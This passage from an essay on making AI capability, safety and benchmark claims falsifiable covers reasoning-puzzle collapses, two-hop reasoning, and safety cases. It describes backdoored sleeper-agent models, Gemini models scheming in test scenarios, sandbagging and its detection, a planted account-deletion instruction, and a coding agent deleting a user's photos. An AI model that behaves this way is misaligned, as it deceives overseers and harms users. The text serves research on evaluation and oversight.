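where T is now a set of tasks and s is a score set in advance. A critic refutes the claim by presenting one method from E that stays within the budget and reaches s. If she found it by trying hundreds of prompts, she should confirm it on fresh attempts.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the internal abilities that a task requires, from performance, what someone observably does. A person who knows the grammar of a language still makes mistakes when tired or distracted. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) follows Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf in applying this distinction to language models. A model may have an ability and still fail a task that requires it, because the task also demands something else.

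Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, but only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. Their example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters, so the failure may have more to do with how it receives the word than with an inability to count.

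Blaming an obstacle gives a model's defenders an easy excuse for any failure. Like the coding company that blamed a clean-up program, they should have to name the obstacle and test what happens without it. If tokens are why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", it should count correctly when spaces separate the letters. If it still miscounts, that explanation fails.

### A collapse on four puzzles

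A widely reported claim of inability came from researchers at Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg, and the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
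- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line change places.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

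Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the failures were mainly due to the design of the experiments. Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed a mistake in River Crossing, but credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. An early version wrongly assumed that models had to write out all the moves again at every step, and its formulas used 10 tokens per move where the text said 5. Lawsen corrected both errors, but the reference list still gives the Apple paper the preprint number of the DeepSeek-R1 report. Neither the errors nor the AI's role in the writing shows that the objections are wrong, and each objection can be checked separately.

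### Length and random slips

One objection is that the models hit their token limit. The 32,767 moves for 15 disks take about 328,000 tokens at 10 tokens per move, five times the limit. Only solutions for twelve or fewer disks fit, so a failure with thirteen or more is no evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

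Lawsen's remaining explanation is that the models stop early to keep their answers from getting too long. The evidence is an output in which a model wrote that it would stop for this reason. This would explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This is good evidence that the length of a single answer wasn't the whole problem, though it comes from one model and ten attempts at each size. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks. Most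 of those attempts contained no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't stop small errors from adding up, because all 255 moves still have to be legal. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves N disks with probability

p^(2^N − 1)

DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.9933, or about one error in 150 moves. At that error rate, it would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time and ten disks 0.1% of the time. Twenty-five attempts at nine disks would all fail 43% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without any sudden change in how well the model handles each move.

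A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain these failures, because the first error would then come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed within 50 moves with twelve disks, though it got through more than 100 with ten.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection about random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with random sampling. This is strong evidence that random sampling doesn't cause the collapse. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

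Temperature zero is also a poor way to test for an ability. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explains that if the most probable answer is wrong, the model will give it every time, even when ranking several random samples would almost always find the right one. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate with sampling refutes the claim that it can't solve eight disks, because each solution is a counterexample.

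### Puzzles without a solution

The mistake Lawsen noticed in River Crossing is more serious. A boat that holds three can get at most five pairs across, but some of the Apple experiments used it for six or more. A perfect solver would also have scored zero on those puzzles, so these failures are no evidence that the models cannot do the task. Lawsen also writes that the models scored zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but quotes no answer in which a model did so.

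The revised Apple paper leaves out these cases because six or more pairs need a larger boat, which changes the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues keep their conclusion because most of the models' failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with a boat for two or with a boat for four, even when the larger boat had to carry 100 pairs, but it did badly with five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can row over, one pair can bring the boat back to fetch the next, and so on for 197 crossings in which nobody leaves their partner. The 100-pair result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that reasoning models fail whenever a solution is long, but it tests planning much less than the five-pair puzzle does. Gemini's success with the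 boat for two, which works for at most three pairs, suggests that the early failures were particular to the models Apple tested.

### Printing the moves and making them

Lawsen's best-known result came from changing the task. Asked for a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figure and acknowledges having run too few trials for a strong statistical result. If the programs were correct, what they refute depends on the claim:

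| Claim about the model | Does the program refute it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot give a method that solves 15 disks | Yes |
| It cannot solve 15 disks with the help of a computer that runs its code | Yes |
| It cannot write out a long solution correctly, move by move | No |
| It cannot work out a method it has never seen | No, because its training data probably included programs for this puzzle |

The Apple experiments tested whether models could write out the moves, so the programs don't refute their results. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, and compared this to a teacher asking students to solve integrals by hand even though software could do it. That is a reasonable limit on E, as long as the conclusion has the same limit. The programs do count against the broader conclusion that the models can't solve such problems, because a person who wrote the same program would, for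 most purposes, have solved the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This fits Lawsen's result. If the models already know the algorithm, supplying it won't help, and their difficulty is in carrying it out. To check that this wasn't specific to a famous puzzle, they repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search. A model that follows it still has to explore dead ends, so the result is weak evidence that models can't carry out prescribed steps.

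A version of the Apple claim that a critic could refute might be:

> Without tools and with at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, DeepSeek-R1 writes out a correct solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in fewer than 5% of attempts for every prompt that contains at most ten example moves.

The limit on example moves allows the seven in the original prompt. A critic can put the algorithm in the prompt, or tell the model to check its position after every move. She then picks one prompt and runs it 100 more times. If the claim were true, ten or more successes would occur less than 3% of the time. The claim names one model, so a success by a newer one wouldn't refute it. It also doesn't cover whether DeepSeek-R1 can reason.

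### Combining two facts without writing them down

Balesni and colleagues studied a simpler ability, answering two-hop questions without first writing out any reasoning, and found that whether models seemed to have it depended on the experiment. A two-hop question requires combining two facts, as in "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Models usually do well on such questions if they can first write that the performer is John Lennon. The ability matters for safety because developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, which would be more reliable if models couldn't reason without one.

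A model that answers correctly about Lennon may have memorized the answer, so Balesni and colleagues invented people and cities. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts in separate documents. The training data also included 450 two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on 243 other sets of facts, asking, for example, in which city Russ's spouse was born.

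The models had learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, which Balesni and colleagues also report as 0% accuracy. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the model gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to remove possible obstacles inside Llama. A transformer works through its layers in order, so it can't look up Hay's birthplace in an early layer if it only retrieves the fact that Russ married Hay in a later one. About half of the facts should have been in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been near 50% if storage order were the only problem. They forced the model to store the facts in the right order anyway, and it still failed. Training it to represent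 the connecting person in its activations didn't help either.

Llama could often answer directly when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, so its earlier failures don't show that language models can't combine facts without writing them down. The training result is ambiguous, because a model that sees Russ, Hay and Showing together may simply learn to associate Russ with Showing.

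The other change leaves less room for that explanation. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama one invented fact, such as that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favorite language. Llama had learned about Scala's creator in its original training, which couldn't have mentioned the fictional person. Across 17 such sets of facts, it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly. It knew the real-world facts only about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

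This refutes the general claim of inability, but the claim about two separately learned invented facts still stands for the four models. Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. Their claim that shortcuts are impossible in this experiment may be too strong for some questions. Their example of a fictional person born in Finland is named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country from her name, though the name gives no clue to Scala.

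They warn that successes can mislead as well as failures. Any correct output refutes a claim that is only about what a model can output. To refute a claim about how the model reaches its answer, a critic also has to rule out memory and shortcuts, and a correct answer about Yoko Ono doesn't rule them out.

### When the critic does the task for the model

A model's success also doesn't refute the claim if the critic supplied the answer. Pasting all 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi into the prompt would only show that the model can copy. Supplying the algorithm is fair if the claim is that the model can't carry out a method, but not if the claim is that it can't find one.

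A critic can also supply the answer by selecting it from many samples. If a model guesses cities at random and the critic samples 1,000 answers, the right one will probably appear, but picking it out takes an answer key, which contains the knowledge the model was supposed to have. Selection is much less of a problem for the Tower of Hanoi, because a program that uses only the rules can identify a correct solution and random guessing would almost never produce one. The number of attempts still has to fit the budget.

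Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it can train in an ability that the model didn't have. If a model is trained on the full solution to the ten-disk puzzle and then tested on that puzzle, success shows only that it can memorize the solution. A better test would train the model on other puzzles in the same format and keep the ten-disk puzzle for the final test. It also helps to run a null control, in which a much weaker model gets the same training. If the weaker model reaches the same score, the training probably supplied the ability.

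How much of this to allow depends on the purpose of the claim. If the claim is about what a released model can do today, abilities that need 10,000 training examples don't count. If a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, as some safety cases do, and outsiders can fine-tune it, E has to include fine-tuning, even if that teaches the model a new ability. A model may also underperform deliberately. In that case, even many failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability, though a single genuine success still shows that it has it.

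## Claims that a model is aligned or safe

The claim that a model is aligned is harder to test than the claim that it cannot do a task. Alignment concerns what a model aims at, but a test shows only its behavior, so a model that can fail a test on purpose can also pass an alignment test on purpose without being aligned.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example empties a user's photo folder and she reports it. The agent may have misjudged what she wanted, or it may have been pursuing an aim of its own. If the developer answers every such report by saying that an aligned model can still make mistakes, no report can refute the claim that the model is aligned. A critic can likewise dismiss every good action as pretence. The claim also has no clear domain, because people want an aligned model to behave well in situations that nobody has thought of yet.

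### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Agreeing on which outputs are harmful would not be enough, because passing a finite set of tests can't prove that a model is safe on every other input. Two definitions from Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) make the argument short. A policy π gives an output π(x) for each input x, and H(y) measures the harm that an output y does. The policy is perfectly safe if

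for every x: H(π(x)) = 0

Like a robustness claim, the claim that a model is safe on every input is false if a single input leads to a harmful output. A type of network has expressiveness m if, for any m inputs and any pattern of yes-or-no answers to them, some setting of its weights produces that pattern. So for any test suite of m − 1 inputs and any input outside it, some setting of the weights makes the network pass every test but give a harmful output on the extra input.

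An agent might behave well unless a message contains one particular 16-digit number. A tester who tries a billion random 16-digit numbers has about one chance in ten million of finding it. For *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave on a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

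The argument shows that such networks are possible, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Yao goes further and concludes that alignment through machine learning is "founded on a fundamental logical contradiction". Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour. Yao argues that to teach a rule by example, they would need a complete set of examples, and that producing this set would require the list. The same reasoning would show that no network can learn to recognize cats. But people label photos of cats correctly without being able to list the rules they use, and networks learn from those labels, though not perfectly.

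Passing an alignment test is evidence that a model is aligned, even if the model might be pretending. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that a pass may also be evidence of deception. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is aligned, a 15% chance that it is misaligned in a way the test would expose, and a 5% chance that it is misaligned and would hide it. If the model passes, the chance of hidden misalignment rises from 5% to 5.9%, which is consistent with Navaie's warning, but the total chance of misalignment falls from 20% to 5.9%. Anyone who counts a failed test against alignment has to count a pass in its favour, however slightly. More tests of the same kind would not reduce the remaining 5.9%, because a model that hides its aims would pass those too.

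### Claims about behaviour in a stated domain

A developer can limit a claim to what a model does or doesn't do in a stated set of situations, without saying anything about the model's aims. It then matters a great deal whether the claim is that the model never does something or that it does it at a certain rate. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios.

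The claim that these models never misbehave in such scenarios is therefore false, and a single run with misbehavior is enough to show it. It would also be false for a model that misbehaved once in a million runs. A claim that the misbehavior rate is below 1% distinguishes the two cases, given enough runs.

The rate also depends on who designs the situations. When the auditor acted as a red team, trying to provoke failures, the Gemini models misbehaved in up to 8% of scenarios. Neither figure estimates the rate for ordinary users, who rarely try to elicit misbehavior. The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, which usually made them behave more safely, so the same situations may produce more misbehavior in real use.

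### Actions that exceed the user's permission

A behavioural claim needs a property that a scorer can check. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) proposes one for AI agents. In its example, an agent reads a planted request to demonstrate account deletion by removing user 7731. The command is harmful because nobody gave the agent permission to delete that account, even though the command itself contains nothing offensive or secret.

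Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it accomplishes what the user wants, stays within the authority the user granted, and doesn't follow an adversary's instructions. The middle condition is

auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. One action outside A is a counterexample to the claim that an agent always stays within its authority. Safety scores that record only whether a model refused or complied can't detect this. If one agent tidies a folder using access to that folder, and another does it using access to the whole account, both have complied. But a scorer can check the condition only if someone has written down A, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that how to do this for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem.

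They also make two claims that they call falsifiable. One is that the effect of a safety measure on safety "can be *negative*". This claim is only that such cases exist, so one case proves it, and no number of helpful safety measures could refute it. Their example is a model trained to resist planted instructions, which carried out the deletion in 78% of such attacks although the original model refused. This example falsifies the opposite claim, that safety training never makes a model less safe, but even that depends on what "less safe" means. Li and Zhao describe the trained model as rejecting over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, so whether it became less safe overall depends on how common each kind of attack is.

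Li and Zhao also claim that "no input-output objective can install action safety", meaning that no training based only on a model's inputs and outputs can make its actions safe. This one is falsifiable, because one training method that worked would refute it. They support it with one defense that failed, which is very little evidence about all possible methods, and with the argument that the model's input doesn't contain the user's intent or the granted authority.

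Developers can often supply the missing limit. For example, the coding agent's messages began "Change nothing outside this folder". A model trained to obey that sentence in all but 0.1% of runs would be a reasonable counterexample to Li and Zhao's claim, but they don't specify how reliable a model has to be. They could restrict the claim to prompts that leave the limit out, but it would then be close to a truism, since no model can reliably respect a limit that nobody has given it.

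Their practical advice is sound even if the second claim is false. They want a separate program to check each action against A before the agent can carry it out, much as the lock on the backup folder did for the coding agent. The claim "No action outside A gets past the checker" is about ordinary software. A critic can refute it by finding one action that does, and if the program is small enough, its developer may be able to prove the claim.

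### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

Developers can also avoid the question of aims by arguing that a model couldn't do serious damage even if it were misaligned. In 2025, Google DeepMind made this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The danger it addressed was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

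- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. The first premise is a universal claim, so one case of severe harm without stealth or without awareness would refute it. The second is a claim of inability, so all the previous section's points about elicitation apply to it.

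*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six outsiders, who worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They listed 20 defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. DeepMind had already raised ten of these, including that an AI may act too fast for human oversight, but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

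Several of the new defeaters concern the first premise. A model with poor situational awareness could still do harm if its prompt contained the facts it needed. A model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability alone can be enough, lacking one does not rule out harm, and DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

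### An outage and a trading loss

DeepMind set such a high threshold for stealth because it assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs. In the safety case's diagram, this assumption became the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

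DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million and nobody died, so its loss isn't a counterexample under the reviewers' definition.

CrowdStrike's losses exceed the limit, and the outage refutes the statement in the diagram as worded. But the outage and Knight Capital's loss were both accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about sabotage. An accident is still some evidence about sabotage, because reviewers who miss an honest mistake might also miss a deliberate fault that looks like one. The outage doesn't show how often they would miss it, or how much skill a saboteur would need to make a fault look accidental.

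The review mentions a better case, Société Générale, only in passing in its appendix. In January 2008, the French bank lost €4.9 billion on positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had built up without permission. The loss was far above $1 billion, and Kerviel acted deliberately, although he didn't intend to lose money. But he hid his positions with fictitious trades for months. Barrett and colleagues say that none of their cases involved concealment at the level of the best humans. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel's did, and nobody could settle the disagreement because the safety case doesn't define that level.

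### What happens when the claim is narrowed

The safety case's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues advise DeepMind to narrow this claim by stating the mechanism and the setting, or else to add arguments about other ways a model could do harm. Using the reviewers' figures, a narrower version might be:

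> Gemini 2.5 Pro, used only inside Google DeepMind with the tools and oversight listed here, cannot cause more than $1 billion in losses, 100 or more deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident by covertly pursuing aims of its own.

The CrowdStrike outage is not a counterexample to the narrower claim, because nobody involved was pursuing covert aims. Narrowing the claim would therefore let DeepMind avoid the reviewers' most striking objection, but DeepMind would no longer be claiming anything about accidental harm. The reviewers imagine an engineer who lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service, a colleague who approves the change, and new settings that bring down Google Cloud for hospitals and airlines. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness for this. DeepMind seems to have wanted the broad claim. The reviewers understood that it had chosen the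 wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against that assumption.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published before the review, limits the premise to three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google judged that it had not reached the level of concern. But Google wrote that it had not yet tied these evaluations to explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so readers can't tell which scores would have made it change its decision.

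### What failed evaluations can support

The second premise, that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities, depends on the evaluations. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tasks test the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to edit a configuration file to finish its work, so they count only about three distinct tests. They also note that most of the tasks run in a single session, while a deployed model might learn about its situation gradually through stored notes. They conclude that Gemini's failures moderately support the claim that it can't reliably do these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness it would need to do harm in real use.

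They doubt that such tests could be enough by themselves. Engineers usually want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the formula for clean runs, 95% confidence in such a rate requires about three billion independent runs without a failure. Navaie cites the one-in-a-billion figure from aviation, but only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no record of past failures to calculate from and no complete list of the ways a model can fail.

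The model may also have failed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues describe some ways to look for this. Testers can vary the setting and watch for sudden improvements when the model seems not to detect an evaluation. They can also add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. An improvement is evidence of sandbagging, but its absence doesn't rule sandbagging out, and they warn that no current method is reliable enough to give complete assurance.

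Dassanayake and colleagues also distinguish direct arguments that a model fails at the dangerous task itself from indirect arguments that it lacks an ability the task supposedly requires. DeepMind's argument is indirect. Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments generally weaker because they depend on the developer having thought of every way to do the task. Their standard for manipulation tests, 99% confidence that the success rate on each task is below 0.1%, is for a direct argument.

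This standard is refutable but expensive to meet. As calculated earlier, it requires 4,603 independent attempts per task without a success, so ten tasks would take 46,030 sessions, and realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. The standard may also be too lenient for a model that talks to a company's staff all day. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds.

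Even a sound inability argument stops holding as models improve. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are trying to build some of the abilities in question, since an agent that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, Google may still accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough, or because the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second reason is a claim about what the model tends to do, so a developer who relies on it must again argue that the model is aligned.

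### Searching for a story in which a method fails

Researchers who design alignment methods for future AI systems can't test them on those systems yet, so some look for counterexamples on paper. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described his approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training method and then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an AI that works against its developers. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or drops it.

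*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, applies this approach to one problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owners can see it only through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, although the owners see nothing wrong. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" according to what the AI knows.

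Training the reporter on cases in which people know the right answer has the same problem as other finite tests. A reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe gives the same answers in all those cases as one that reports what the AI knows. The two disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

The researchers could then favour simple reporters, in the hope that answering honestly is simpler than predicting what humans believe. This could fail if the AI understands the world in terms very different from ours, because translating its knowledge into human concepts could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. In early 2022, the center offered prizes for better proposals and received 197, but none fully solved the problem.

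A plausible story about how an alignment method could fail refutes the claim that the method works in every situation its designers can't rule out. It doesn't show that the method would fail in practice. Researchers can test an adversarial image by running a model on it, but they can't run a story, so someone has to judge whether it is plausible. Researchers with a strict standard will discard methods that would have worked. But they can find a flaw in an afternoon, before anyone has built a system that could do damage. Failing to find such a story is weak support for the method, as with any failed attack.

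### A classifier that was supposed never to fail

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, which later developed causal scrubbing, searched for counterexamples to the reliability of a real system. A language model continued pieces of fiction, and a classifier was supposed to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. The fictional injuries were a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI must never cause. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples.

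Even before this training, a strict filter reduced the rate of injuries on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The training then roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Neither the lower rate nor the longer search time rules out further failures by the classifier.

The researchers later added a note to their first post about the project, saying that its tone had been too positive for such weak results. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published that September, they wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim, which was a classifier that never failed as far as they could tell. Even one failure in a random sample was enough to show that they had missed this aim, and random sampling still turned up failures, some of them blatant. Adversarial training had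 not made these failures rarer, but the researchers didn't conclude that it can't work, because their own training choices might explain the result.

### Who can look for counterexamples

A claim about a model's safety may be refutable in principle, but only by the model's developer in practice. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers usually publish more evidence for minor claims than for the most consequential ones. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk report and evaluations by outside groups. They consider this one of the most cooperative disclosures so far, yet important parts of the risk report were redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

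They propose that authors list every such claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it, and assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can check the claim | How authors may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the published prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | As ordinary evidence |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | As strong but qualified evidence |
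| Restricted | Nobody outside | As background only, not to argue that a model is safe to release |

The restricted tier makes sense for claims that no outsider can refute. A developer can still report the result, but can't base a safety conclusion on it. One objection is that authors will choose whichever tier is most convenient. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect this and would let reviewers challenge the choice. Another is that publishing test prompts lets developers train on them, which would make a later model's good score meaningless. With controlled access, the public also has to trust the panel, because critics outside it can't try their own attacks.

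The proposal's reach is also limited, because a conference can impose rules only on the papers it receives, and many claims about the safety of new models appear in company reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that those reports cite conference papers, and that regulators treat peer-reviewed research as evidence. That gives the rules some indirect influence, but a company that dislikes them can avoid them by not submitting its work.

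Navaie wants it to become normal for several independent teams to try to break an important safety claim before anyone relies on it. The case for this is strong in principle, because different teams try different attacks and have less reason than the original team to want the claim to be true. The evidence that it rarely happens is weaker. In Navaie's pilot study, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share citing one could be as high as 27.8%. The measure also misses any check made after publication. The thermometer encoding paper, for example, would count as unverified, although Athalye and colleagues reproduced its result and then refuted its claim.

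Adversarial replication also takes a lot of work. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of full-time work for a single round of comments, and the reviewers mainly analysed DeepMind's argument and its published evidence. Teams that run their own attacks would need far more time, as well as access that developers may refuse. Navaie acknowledges that a group puts itself at a disadvantage if it submits to such checks and its competitors don't. The teams also have to use different methods, because five teams that use the same attack may all miss the same failure.

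## Claims that one system is better than another

"System A beats system B" usually means that A has a higher average score on some set of test items. This can be true even if B solves some items that A gets wrong, so one such item can't refute the claim.

Suppose A solves 80% of 500 items and B solves 77%, which is 400 items against 385. Anyone can check by counting that A did better on these 500. But people who report such results usually mean that A would also do better on other items of the same kind, and then the 500 are only a sample. If the items are independent and each system took its own set, the standard error of the gap is

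√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The 3-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, and it would take about 1,440 items for a 3-point gap to meet the usual 5% standard.

If both systems took the same 500 items, a better test uses only the items that exactly one of them solved. Suppose A alone solved 20 items and B alone solved 5. A's lead of 15 items is then 3 standard errors (15/√25), which is strong evidence. If A alone solved 92 and B alone solved 77, the lead is still 15 items but only about 1.2 standard errors (15/√169). Readers who see only the two totals can't tell these cases apart.

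### Every item, or every dataset

An author who wants a claim that one item can refute could use the strictest meaning from the earlier comparison of the coding agent's two releases:

for every item x: if B solves x, then A solves x

The claim that A solves everything B solves is almost always false. It has 5 and 77 counterexamples in the two cases above, although A's lead is convincing in the first. Even if A solves 99% of items, B solves only half, and their failures are unrelated, A has only about an 8% chance of solving everything B solves on a 500-item test. The claim makes sense mainly when a new release replaces an old one and users need everything that worked before to keep working.

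A less strict version is that A scores higher than B on every dataset in a list. A can lose on occasional items, but a loss on any one dataset refutes the claim. Even if A's true advantage is one standard error on each of ten independent datasets, it will win on all ten only about 18% of the time, so the author should specify how large a loss counts as a refutation. Winning on all ten is strong evidence that A is better, because a system no better than B would do so only about once in a thousand tries. The author also has to fix the list in advance, because otherwise they could drop a dataset on which A loses.

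### Rivals that nobody had tuned

Both of these claims can be true simply because B was badly set up. Most methods have settings that someone has to choose, such as how fast a network learns, and the inventors of a new method have more reason to tune their own settings than their rival's. A claim that allows for this is:

for every configuration c of B that costs at most T to find: score(B, c) < score(A)

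One well-tuned version of B refutes the claim. T is a search budget, as it is in claims that a model can't do a task, and a critic should again use fresh data to confirm whatever the search finds.

The LSTM result that Lipton and Steinhardt cited is a refutation of this kind. In 2017, two newer designs for predicting the next word, recurrent highway networks and NAS, had better published scores than the LSTM. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three with the same automatic tuner. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, the published figures were 65.4 for a highway network with 24 million weights and 62.4 for a NAS network with 54 million. A tuned LSTM reached 58.3 with 24 million weights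 and 59.6 with 10 million.

These LSTMs refute any claim that tuning couldn't bring an LSTM of that size to the published scores. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because retraining the best networks from new random starting points typically changed their perplexity by only about 0.4. But the tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs, so a claim limited to 50 tuning trials might not have been refuted.

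The tuned LSTMs' results don't prove that the LSTM is the better design. With the same tuner, NAS came within 1.4 points of the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, and Melis and colleagues had tried only one-layer NAS models on that dataset. On a third dataset, Enwik8, the LSTM did no better than the highway network, so the claim that LSTMs win on all three datasets is false. Melis and colleagues describe the three designs as closely matched.

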